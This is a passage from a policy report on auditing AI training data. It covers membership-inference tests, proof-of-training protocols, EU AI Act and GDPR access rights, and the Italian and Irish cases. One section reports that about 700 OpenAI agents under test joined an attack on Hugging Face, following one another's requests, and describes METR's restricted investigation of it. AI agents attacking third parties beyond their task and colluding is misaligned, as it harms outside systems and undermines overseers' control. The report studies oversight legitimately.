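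3. Measure how well each reference model predicts the document's text. This produces one set of scores from models that trained on the document and another from models that did not.
4. Measure how well the suspect model predicts the same text, and calculate which set its score fits better.
5. Choose a cut-off for calling the document a member. A strict cut-off produces fewer false accusations but misses more documents that the developer used.

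Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models on text from C4, with up to 1 billion parameters each. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for all models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over the data, and was 0.553 for the largest, barely better than guessing. Repetition made detection easier. Training one small model with two passes over half as much text raised its AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

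Weaker methods do not require training reference models, and some papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8 for them. But those papers compared older documents that the model had trained on with newer ones that it had not, so the methods may have detected the age of the text. On several such benchmarks, classifiers that did not use the model at all did better than the published methods.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that these tests have a more basic problem than inaccuracy. To convince a court, an author has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer had not used the work. Measuring that rate requires versions of the same model trained without the work, but the author cannot train them and does not know what else the dataset contained. Testing the model on other documents is a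 poor substitute unless they differ from the work only by chance.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how a developer could exploit this weakness in court. Membership tests often gave positive results for unused records that closely resembled a training record. The developer could demonstrate this to the judge and discredit the auditor.

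Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof instead. An author can publish a "canary", a random string placed in the work. If the author picks it at random from 1,000 candidates and keeps the other 999 private, a model that never trained on the work has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking the published string above all the others. The author can also watermark the text, or get the model to reproduce the work. The first two methods cannot help with works that developers collected before their authors marked them. The third fails when a model has learned from a work but does not reproduce it.

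The best recent evidence comes from an experiment that supplied the missing comparison. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own model was an ideal reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, but without the insertions.

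Even with this reference, which no real auditor would have, the main test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents when set to wrongly flag 1% of the others. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 1,000. At those rates, the test would correctly flag 38 articles and wrongly flag 90. A refined version with separate cut-offs for each type of text caught 31.4%. Tests with no reference model performed close to chance when the researchers pooled all types of text.

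Banaei and colleagues also found that training on some arXiv papers made the model better at predicting others that it had not trained on. This improvement was almost twice as large as the additional gain from training on the predicted paper itself. A scientist who saw only that the new model predicted her paper better than the old model did could easily conclude, wrongly, that the new model had trained on it.

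Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published model from before the training stage. Repetition also made documents easier to detect, and the test caught most arXiv papers once the model had been trained on them between four and eight times.

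To use the paired test, a publisher would need a close reference model and comparable articles that the developer certainly had not seen, such as unpublished ones. Such a model usually requires most of the developer's data, so the method works best on open developers, whose data anyone can search directly. The experiment covered only one small model and one stage of its training.

### Proving that the data shown is the data used

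Even when an auditor gets to see a dataset, the developer may have removed pirated books or abuse images before the inspection.

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to show later that its files have not changed. Before training, it computes a hash of every file, combines the hashes into one short value and deposits that value with a regulator, who learns almost nothing about the contents. If anyone then changes a single character, the value recomputed from the files will not match the deposited one. However, the commitment does not show that the developer trained on those files, or that it used no others.

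Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to fill this gap in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Under a "proof of training data", the developer also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and commits to the random numbers that determine the order of the data. A verifier can then repeat the training between two checkpoints and check whether the result matches the second one. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint predicts the most recent training data unusually well, because models temporarily overfit to the data they were just trained on.

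The experiment on OLMo 2 supports both ideas. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the order of the training data from a published random seed and followed it for 50 billion tokens. They also found that documents inserted early in the training stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. A verifier with the intermediate checkpoints could therefore see evidence that has largely disappeared from the finished model.

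Repeating the training takes a lot of computation. The OLMo 2 stage had 24 checkpoints at roughly equal intervals, so checking one interval takes about a twenty-fourth of the computation for the whole stage. If the developer had used undisclosed data in six intervals, a verifier who repeated three at random would have a 60% chance of picking at least one of them. With only one such interval, the chance would be 12.5%. Two runs on different hardware can also produce slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match, which could let a small amount of undisclosed data go unnoticed.

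*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) replaces the repeated training with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about its data without showing the data to anyone. The developer proves that training on the committed dataset produced the committed model, and can then answer an auditor's questions with further proofs. The paper demonstrates this method on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with today's language models. Producing the proofs also takes far more computation than the training itself.

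Auditors cannot apply any of these protocols retroactively to a model whose developer made no commitments and kept no checkpoints. The protocols also do not show whether the developer had a right to the data, because a pirated copy of a book has the same hash as a licensed copy if the files are identical.

### The case for a legal right

That last problem is the strongest reason for giving someone a right to see a developer's records. Two developers could train on the same text, one with permission and one without, and end up with the same model, so no test of the model could show which developer had permission. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues doubt that training data can establish how a system behaves, but they suggest requiring developers to disclose how they obtained each item and to justify how they collected and cleaned the data.

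Developers could grant such access voluntarily, but they would then choose the auditors, the questions and the material. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 works on audits of complete AI systems and found that access to information and resources significantly influences how auditors design their work. Auditors who get only part of the evidence will tend to ask the questions they can answer with it.

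The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents illustrates this. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a hacking benchmark when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

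OpenAI added one of the seven agreed questions and chose the period that the researchers could examine during their six days at its offices. It could redact any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

The agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this explanation. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property.

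The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. METR also admits to a subtler conflict of interest, because its work depends on good relations with AI companies and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. METR says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. It says OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

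The arrangement had strengths. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited the investigators back twice after they raised problems with the evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received a broader set of 1,196. To check whether it was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of training data could similarly draw pages from a crawler's log and trace each one into the dataset or to the filter that removed it.

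METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the assessment informed the company's own analysis. The two reports came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR had not seen OpenAI's in advance, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised the terms as extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents.

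A legal right of access would remove auditors' fear of not being invited back, and could let a court or regulator settle disputes over redactions. But a company under compulsion might hand over only the legal minimum, whereas OpenAI's staff answered questions and supplied more evidence than they had first agreed to. A law would therefore need to cover follow-up requests and explanations from staff as well as the first delivery of files.

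### Replies to the case for access

Because a right to inspect data is burdensome, some researchers would start with the model. In *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum for auditors. It exposes little proprietary information, works for any kind of model and lets auditors test situations that have not yet occurred. This minimum is sensible for questions about behaviour, but Cen and Alur acknowledge that testing a finished model ignores the developer's intentions and process, and that black-box access alone can be inefficient or ineffective.

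They also suggest treating an audit as a statistical test in which the law decides who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a developer complied, the auditor has to produce the evidence, and weak membership tests give authors little evidence to use. If the law presumed that the developer had not complied, developers would have a reason to commit to their data before training.

The volume of data is a practical objection to giving auditors access. METR's investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data when drafting a figure. A training dataset is far larger. Even at the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, a model would need about ten days to read the nearly 6 trillion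 tokens of the Olmo 3 mix once. But auditors rarely need to read everything. Thiel found illegal images by searching, and auditors can search for one author's books without assessing every other document.

Privacy and secrecy are harder problems, because training data can include private conversations and licensed archives. Brundage and colleagues warn that deep access could expose valuable or security-critical assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. They recommend secure environments, like the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues describe. OpenAI handled the risk partly by limiting publication. The investigators read unredacted transcripts on its premises but could quote only thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. Cen and colleagues think the training procedure is more likely than the data to reveal trade secrets. Both points are reasons to let auditors inspect the data under controlled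 conditions, rather than publishing it or refusing access.

The most fundamental objection is that a model's behavior matters more than its training data. Cen and colleagues point out that a model trained on pristine data can still be bad. Anyone who wants to know whether a hiring system discriminates should therefore test the system. But a person it rejects may also want to know why, and poorly cleaned training data could be grounds for contesting the decision. A developer may break the law just by possessing pirated books, private medical records or images of child abuse, whatever the finished model does.

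## European inspectors: high-risk systems and personal data

European Union law gives public authorities two rights to see training data. The first, in the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), covers systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. Its wording is probably the strongest of any law in force, but authorities cannot do much with it until December 2027. The second, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and covers personal data in any system. Italy and Ireland have used the GDPR to investigate how OpenAI and X trained their models, but neither case's public record mentions anyone inspecting a training dataset.

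### What "full access" covers

Article 74(12) of the AI Act requires providers to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing datasets. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the current text. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with EU law. Financial supervisors do this for systems used by banks, and data protection authorities or similar bodies do it for systems used by police, border guards and courts.

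*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definitions of training, validation and testing data. Training data sets the values that a system learns, validation data helps the developer tune the training, and testing data measures the result. The definition of training data makes no exception for later stages of training, so it should include fine-tuning data.

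Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. AI in products such as medical devices and machinery can also be high-risk. A provider may declare that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, and an authority can re-examine the provider's decision.

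Authorities may use Article 74(12) only where relevant and only as far as their tasks require. Under Article 78, they may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. A provider could cite these limits to offer a sample instead of the whole dataset. A sample might be enough to measure a common property, but not to find faults as rare as the illegal images in LAION-5B.

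Article 74(12) allows remote access, through a programming interface or similar tools, "where appropriate and subject to security safeguards". It does not specify whether the authority or the provider chooses the method. Authorities may evidently hold copies too, since Article 78 requires them to delete data once they no longer need it.

An authority's right to see data that a provider removed is less clear. The right of access covers datasets "used for the development" of the system, and a provider could argue that it never used the records it filtered out. The provider must document how it cleaned the data, but a description would not include removal rates like those Dodge and colleagues calculated for C4.

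The data may also no longer exist. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the records it lists do not include the datasets. Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for retaining data but does not say for how long. A provider could therefore delete a dataset under its own retention policy before an authority asks for it.

Many tools also run on another company's general-purpose model, whose training data the tool's provider has never seen. If an authority cannot finish its investigation without information about that model, it can ask the AI Office for it. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises such models under separate rules, and it has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

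Source code has stricter protection than training data. Under Article 74(13), an authority can get access only by making a reasoned request. It must also need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and must have exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these conditions cover filtering scripts, which shape the dataset but may not be part of the system that the provider sells.

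### Why most systems escape the certifiers

Market surveillance authorities usually act once a system is on sale. Notified bodies, the organisations that governments designate to certify products, can examine it before then. Annex VII gives them the same full access to the datasets, again only where relevant and necessary. If other reasonable means fail, they can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters.

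Notified bodies check the training data against Article 10, which requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine them for bias. If the training data does not meet these requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain what is wrong with the data, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After granting a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits and can enter the premises where the provider designs and tests the system. No other part of the Act provides for such close inspection without suspicion of wrongdoing.

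However, few of the systems listed in Annex III will go through outside certification. In seven of the eight areas, including employment, education and credit, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider verifies its own quality management, reads its technical documentation and confirms that its development process matches the documents. Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, can choose internal control only if they have fully applied the EU's recognised technical standards. The Commission can extend outside certification to the other seven areas.

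AI in a regulated product follows that product's certification rules. If those rules require a notified body, that body has the same access to the data. If they let the manufacturer certify the product itself, adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require an outside assessor.

Certifiers, known as notified bodies, are also less independent than the authorities because the provider chooses them and normally pays them. The hired auditors whose contracts Brundage and colleagues describe are in a similar position.

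### Equality bodies and everyone else

Article 77 concerns public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. The original version, available on ai-act-law.eu, an online edition of the Act, let these bodies request and access any documentation created or maintained under the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, makes them go through the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, obtain the material from the provider "without undue delay". An equality body that suspects discrimination now depends on that authority to act promptly, but it can request "information" as well as documentation.

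The article does not mention datasets. The documentation should at least show equality bodies where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. It should also give the reasons for key design choices, which partly meets Orr's objection that lists of data hide the developer's reasoning. If the documents are not enough, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system.

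In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) called for changes that would help such bodies obtain, understand and use the documents promptly. It also complained that the Omnibus proposals were moving ahead without an adequate impact assessment.

Independent researchers, journalists and civil society groups have no right of access to training data under these rules. Under Article 85 they can complain to an authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to show them the evidence. People affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation, but not for the training data. In cases that the AI Office handles, it may appoint independent outside experts and auditors, who could include researchers.

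Article 78 protects trade secrets by binding everyone who receives the data, including outside experts, to confidentiality. It does not give providers a general right to withhold data because it is secret. But under Article 78, outsiders may learn an authority's conclusion without being able to check it, and once the authority has deleted its copy of the data, a later investigator may have nothing to re-examine.

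Zaccour and colleagues' criticism that AI lacks auditors with mandated access still largely applies. The AI Act creates such auditors only for the minority of systems that need a notified body. For other systems, a public authority will examine the data in detail only if it has the staff and chooses to request access.

### What refusal costs

The Act sets clearer penalties for giving faulty information than for refusing to give any. Under Article 99, a provider that gives an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A breach of Article 74(12) is not on the list of offences in the next tier, which carries fines of up to €15 million or 3%.

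An authority could still reach that tier indirectly, because the list includes a provider's duties under Article 16. One of these is to demonstrate that its system complies when an authority makes a reasoned request, and a provider that withholds its training data may be unable to do so. Member states must also set penalties for any other infringement of the Act, so the penalty for simply refusing access could differ between countries.

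The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's powers and made it solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Osborne Clarke's copy, the office can ask for datasets by "simple request", which a company may decline, or by formal decision. A company that ignores a decision can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The office can also impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can order a company to preserve data and documents, which would stop a dataset from disappearing during an investigation. The Act does not spell out a matching power for national authorities.

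### A power waiting for its duties

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 74(12) but postponed most of the rules that give it effect. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

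Article 74 was not postponed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not delay began to apply that day. But the delayed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, the data standards in Article 10 and the provider's duty to demonstrate compliance. Until they apply, no system is legally high-risk, so authorities have no systems on which to use their right to inspect high-risk systems' data. The power therefore has no record of use, and nobody knows how authorities or courts will interpret "necessary" or "full".

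Some older systems may stay out of inspectors' reach even after December 2027. The original Act exempted high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus kept this grace period and clarified its scope. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

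*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues that lawmakers should not have reopened the Act before key parts had begun to apply. The Commission had proposed that providers who declare a listed system not high-risk should no longer have to enter it in a public EU database. The final law keeps this requirement, which EDRi welcomed, though it says the requirement was weakened. The database matters for access because an authority can't question how a provider classified a system if it doesn't know the system exists.

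### The older power in the GDPR

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority order a company to supply any information the authority needs for its tasks. The authority can also obtain access to all the personal data it needs, carry out audits, and enter premises and examine equipment, subject to national procedural law. Although the article does not mention AI, these powers extend to much of what AI companies train on, including the pretraining data of general-purpose models, because web text, user conversations and job applications all contain personal data.

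The GDPR also explicitly allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a company that denies access in breach of Article 58. The authority can also ban the company from processing the data.

A data protection authority can ask whether a company had a legal basis for using people's data and whether it told them about that use, but it has no general mandate to check whether the training data contains pirated books or questions from the tests used to evaluate the model.

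| Who is asking | What they can see | When the right takes effect | Highest fine for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and datasets of high-risk systems, with source code as a last resort | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products | Set by national law, possibly €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Notified body | The same datasets, with the model as a last resort | The same dates | None listed, but it can withhold the certificate |
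| Equality body | Information and documentation, through the market surveillance authority | The same dates | None for refusing the equality body itself |
| Data protection authority | Personal data, other information and premises | Since May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Researcher, journalist or charity | Nothing under these provisions | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Italy against OpenAI

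Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to test the GDPR on a large language model. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

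According to the later judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy on 30 March 2023. It suspended the ban twelve days later, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and ordered several measures, including a public information campaign. It requested information in April and October 2023, and OpenAI replied in writing in May and November. In January 2024, the Garante formally accused the company of breaking the GDPR. OpenAI answered in writing and at a hearing.

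On 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign across Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not proved that, before training began, it had identified a legal basis for training ChatGPT's models on personal data. The other findings concerned the unreported data breach, the privacy policy, age checks and OpenAI's failure to run the earlier campaign.

The GDPR makes companies responsible for proving that they comply, so the Garante could reach its finding on training without opening the dataset. It only needed to check whether OpenAI had recorded its legal reasoning at the time. The judgment describes information requests, written replies and a hearing, and mentions no inspection of training data. This approach can identify missing paperwork, but it could not have shown whose data OpenAI used or whether its filters removed sensitive details.

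OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025, the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, it annulled the Garante's entire decision because the wrong country's authority had made it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante's accusation, the Irish regulator confirmed OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision.

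The Garante argued that this rule applied only to continuing violations. It had passed those to Ireland and kept the ones that OpenAI had completed before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for the distinction. It also objected that judges would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before deciding who had the power to investigate it. Other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

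The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress in an analysis that PPC Land reports. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the result a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. The judgment came from a court of first instance, but Italian law allows no ordinary appeal in such cases, only a challenge on points of law before the Court of Cassation. The fine is void unless that court restores it.

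According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was Europe's only fine of its kind, and the Garante had already removed the decision from its website. Three years of investigation and litigation therefore produced no binding ruling on how a developer must justify its training data. A developer can also change its regulator partway through a case by opening an office in another EU country, so one authority may gather the evidence and another decide the case.

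### Ireland and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads GDPR cases against the social network X because X runs its EU operations from Dublin. In July 2024, X changed its settings related to using public posts to train Grok, xAI's AI model. The regulator went to court to stop X from using EU users' data without consent, as Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data* reports. The case ended quickly, and according to Pinsent Masons, X promised never to train Grok on EU users' data again and deleted the data it had already used.

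On 11 April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into the use of European users' public posts to train Grok. It said it would examine, among other things, whether the processing was lawful and transparent. X could face a fine of up to 4% of its global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025). The inquiry appears not to have produced a decision by December 2026. In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok.

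The announcement of the 2025 inquiry does not mention an inspection of training data, and it is not public whether investigators have seen any. They could answer much of the transparency question from X's notices to users. But to confirm that X kept its 2024 promise, they would need to search the training dataset for posts by European users and trace when X collected them.

The deletion protected users, but it also removed the evidence of which posts X had used, unless someone kept a copy or a log. Deleting the posts would not by itself remove what a model had already learned from them.

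### A hiring tool, from suspicion to appeal

Suppose a company with 120 employees and an annual turnover of €20 million launches a tool in January 2028 that ranks job applicants. It trained the tool on 50,000 past applications, each labelled to show whether the employer had invited the applicant to an interview. A rejected applicant complains to the national market surveillance authority that the tool favours men.

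The authority first confirms that it has jurisdiction. Evaluating job candidates is a listed high-risk use, and the provider did not develop the general-purpose model on which its system is built, so the case doesn't belong to the AI Office. Because the provider assessed its own system, no certifier has seen the training data. The technical documentation describes the data as applications to European employers and gives no figures by sex.

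The authority then sends a reasoned request under Article 74(12) for the applications, the interview outcomes and the applicants' sex. The company offers a sample. If the authority controls how it is drawn, 2,000 records may be enough. Suppose the full dataset covers 10,000 women, of whom 10% got an interview, and 40,000 men, of whom 20% did. A typical sample would include about 400 women and 1,600 men, and would show a gap of ten percentage points, give or take about 3.5. That would be strong evidence that the past decisions were skewed, but not that the tool discriminates, since the company may have corrected for the skew.

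The authority cannot tell from a sample whether the company removed records before handing over the dataset, but it could compare the number of applications in the dataset with the records of the employers that supplied them. If the ranking model is small enough, the authority could also retrain it on the dataset and check whether the result matches the tool on sale. If it needs the company's source code to do this, it can now argue that the data and documentation were insufficient.

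The company might refuse, citing trade secrets and applicants' privacy, but Article 78 already requires the authority to protect both, so neither is a strong reason. The authority could treat the refusal as a failure to demonstrate compliance. For small companies, however, the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, which here is 3% of €20 million, or €600,000. If the company instead hands over a dataset with the awkward records missing, the maximum is 1%, or €200,000, so it risks a smaller fine by misleading the authority than by refusing openly.

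The threat of losing access to the market may matter more. If the authority finds that the tool breaks the Act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the tool from the national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

The company can challenge the fine or the ban in court, because the Act requires effective judicial remedies. If the case took as long as OpenAI's, the judgment would come after about 16 months, and a court might suspend the fine in the meantime. The applicant who complained would have no right under the Act to see the records at any stage.

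Job applications are personal data, so a data protection authority could demand the same records now, without waiting until 2028, under Article 58 of the GDPR if it suspected that the company was using the applications unlawfully or unfairly. The GDPR has no lower cap on fines for small companies, so the same refusal could in principle bring this one a fine of up to €20 million.

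## Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The right to inspect the data behind a hiring or credit tool does not cover the large language model the tool may run on. The AI Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model because it can do many tasks. Providers of these models must publish a summary of their training data and keep more detailed documentation for regulators. The Commission can demand information from providers and evaluate their models, but none of these rules expressly gives anyone a right to see a training dataset.

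### The public summary, field by field

Under Article 53(1)(d), a provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used to train its model. The provider must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 and publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market. This also applies to models that anyone can download. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but need not cover documents that a finished model only looks up to answer a question.

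The provider first identifies itself and the model, then describes the kinds of data, the languages and the date of the latest collection. It can give the size by ticking one of three boxes, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. C4's 156 billion tokens and the Olmo 3 mix's nearly 6 trillion would fall into the same box, although the Olmo 3 mix is about 38 times larger. Providers count their data after filtering, so readers cannot work out how much the filtering removed.

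Most of the template concerns where the data came from.

| Source | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kinds of data | The rightsholders and the datasets |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
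| Web pages it crawled | Crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, dates, types of site, top domains | Other domains and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts and dates |
| Synthetic data | Names of the generating models on the market, information about any others | Amounts and instructions |
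| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in words | Amounts |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. If a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, and the provider could leave C4 unnamed because it is smaller than that.

For web pages, the provider lists the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 20 million domains would have to list 2 million of them, and a small company with the same crawl only 1,000. The ranking favours big sites, so a local newspaper could easily be missing from either list.

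The list also covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl's archive counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took the newspaper's article from there would not have to list the newspaper's domain, however much text it took. A developer that built its web collection from Common Crawl, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, could leave all of those sites off the list.

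The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain and trained on its content.

### Little about filtering

The last part of the template covers how the provider processed its data. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and the provider must describe how it respected opt-outs. It must also describe in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child abuse images and terrorist material. It may mention blocklists, keywords or classifiers, but does not have to reveal details it considers internal business practices or trade secrets.

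The template explicitly excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing text that makes the model more capable. The provider also does not have to publish what proportion of the training data came from each source.

These limits would hide most of what researchers found in C4. The words on C4's blocklist were offensive, not illegal, so its developers could have argued that they did not need to mention the filter, which removed so much African American English. OpenAI could have made the same argument about its DALL·E 2 filter, since many violent or sexual images are legal.

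### How much detail is sufficient

Under Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, it could list the main data collections and explain the other sources in words. However, the summary is also meant to help copyright holders and others exercise and enforce their rights.

The Commission decided that requiring details of individual works would go beyond a "summary". It also wanted to protect providers' trade secrets, including how they curate their data. Before deciding, it received more than 430 responses to a consultation and then comments from 111 organisations and other interested parties.

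Before the template came out, CSPLA (2024), a French advisory council on copyright, argued for much more disclosure. It held that the Act does not rule out a list of the protected works used for training, and that a summary must cover more than the main sources.

*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, takes a position between the two. It welcomed the Commission's broad scope and categories of source but criticised the wide size ranges. Open Future had proposed its own template with exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, sees the short list of domains as policymakers' workaround, since no authority has the information to calculate what developers owe for each work.

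The Commission's reading fits the word "summary" better than the French council's, but it serves the stated purpose poorly. A large publisher may learn from a list of domains that a provider scraped its site, but a novelist cannot learn from it whether the provider used her book. The AI Office will not find out for her either, because it checks how the provider filled in the template but does not look for specific works in the training data. As the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains, rightsholders still have to prove in national courts that a provider used their content, although some pending proposals elsewhere would create a presumption of use.

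The Commission could narrow this gap without requiring a published list of works. It could require providers to answer rightsholders' requests, and to do so for individual works as well as domains. The provider would keep the rest of its sources private, and the novelist would learn whether her book was used, though she would still have to trust the provider's search.

### Documentation for regulators only

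Providers have to reveal much more about filtering in the technical documentation described in Annex XI of the Act. They must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It has to cover the type and provenance of the data and how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it. It must also give the number of data points and any methods used to detect unsuitable sources and biases.

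An official who read such documentation for C4 should therefore learn about the word list but perhaps not its effects, because Annex XI does not specifically require removal rates and lets the level of detail vary with the model's size and risk. The provider also writes the documentation itself, and the official cannot verify it without other evidence.

Rightsholders and researchers have no right to read a model's technical documentation, and the officials who can read it must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version, which includes the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it.

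Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A small open-source developer may therefore have to publish a summary without having to give regulators a more detailed one.

### Whether the Commission can see the data

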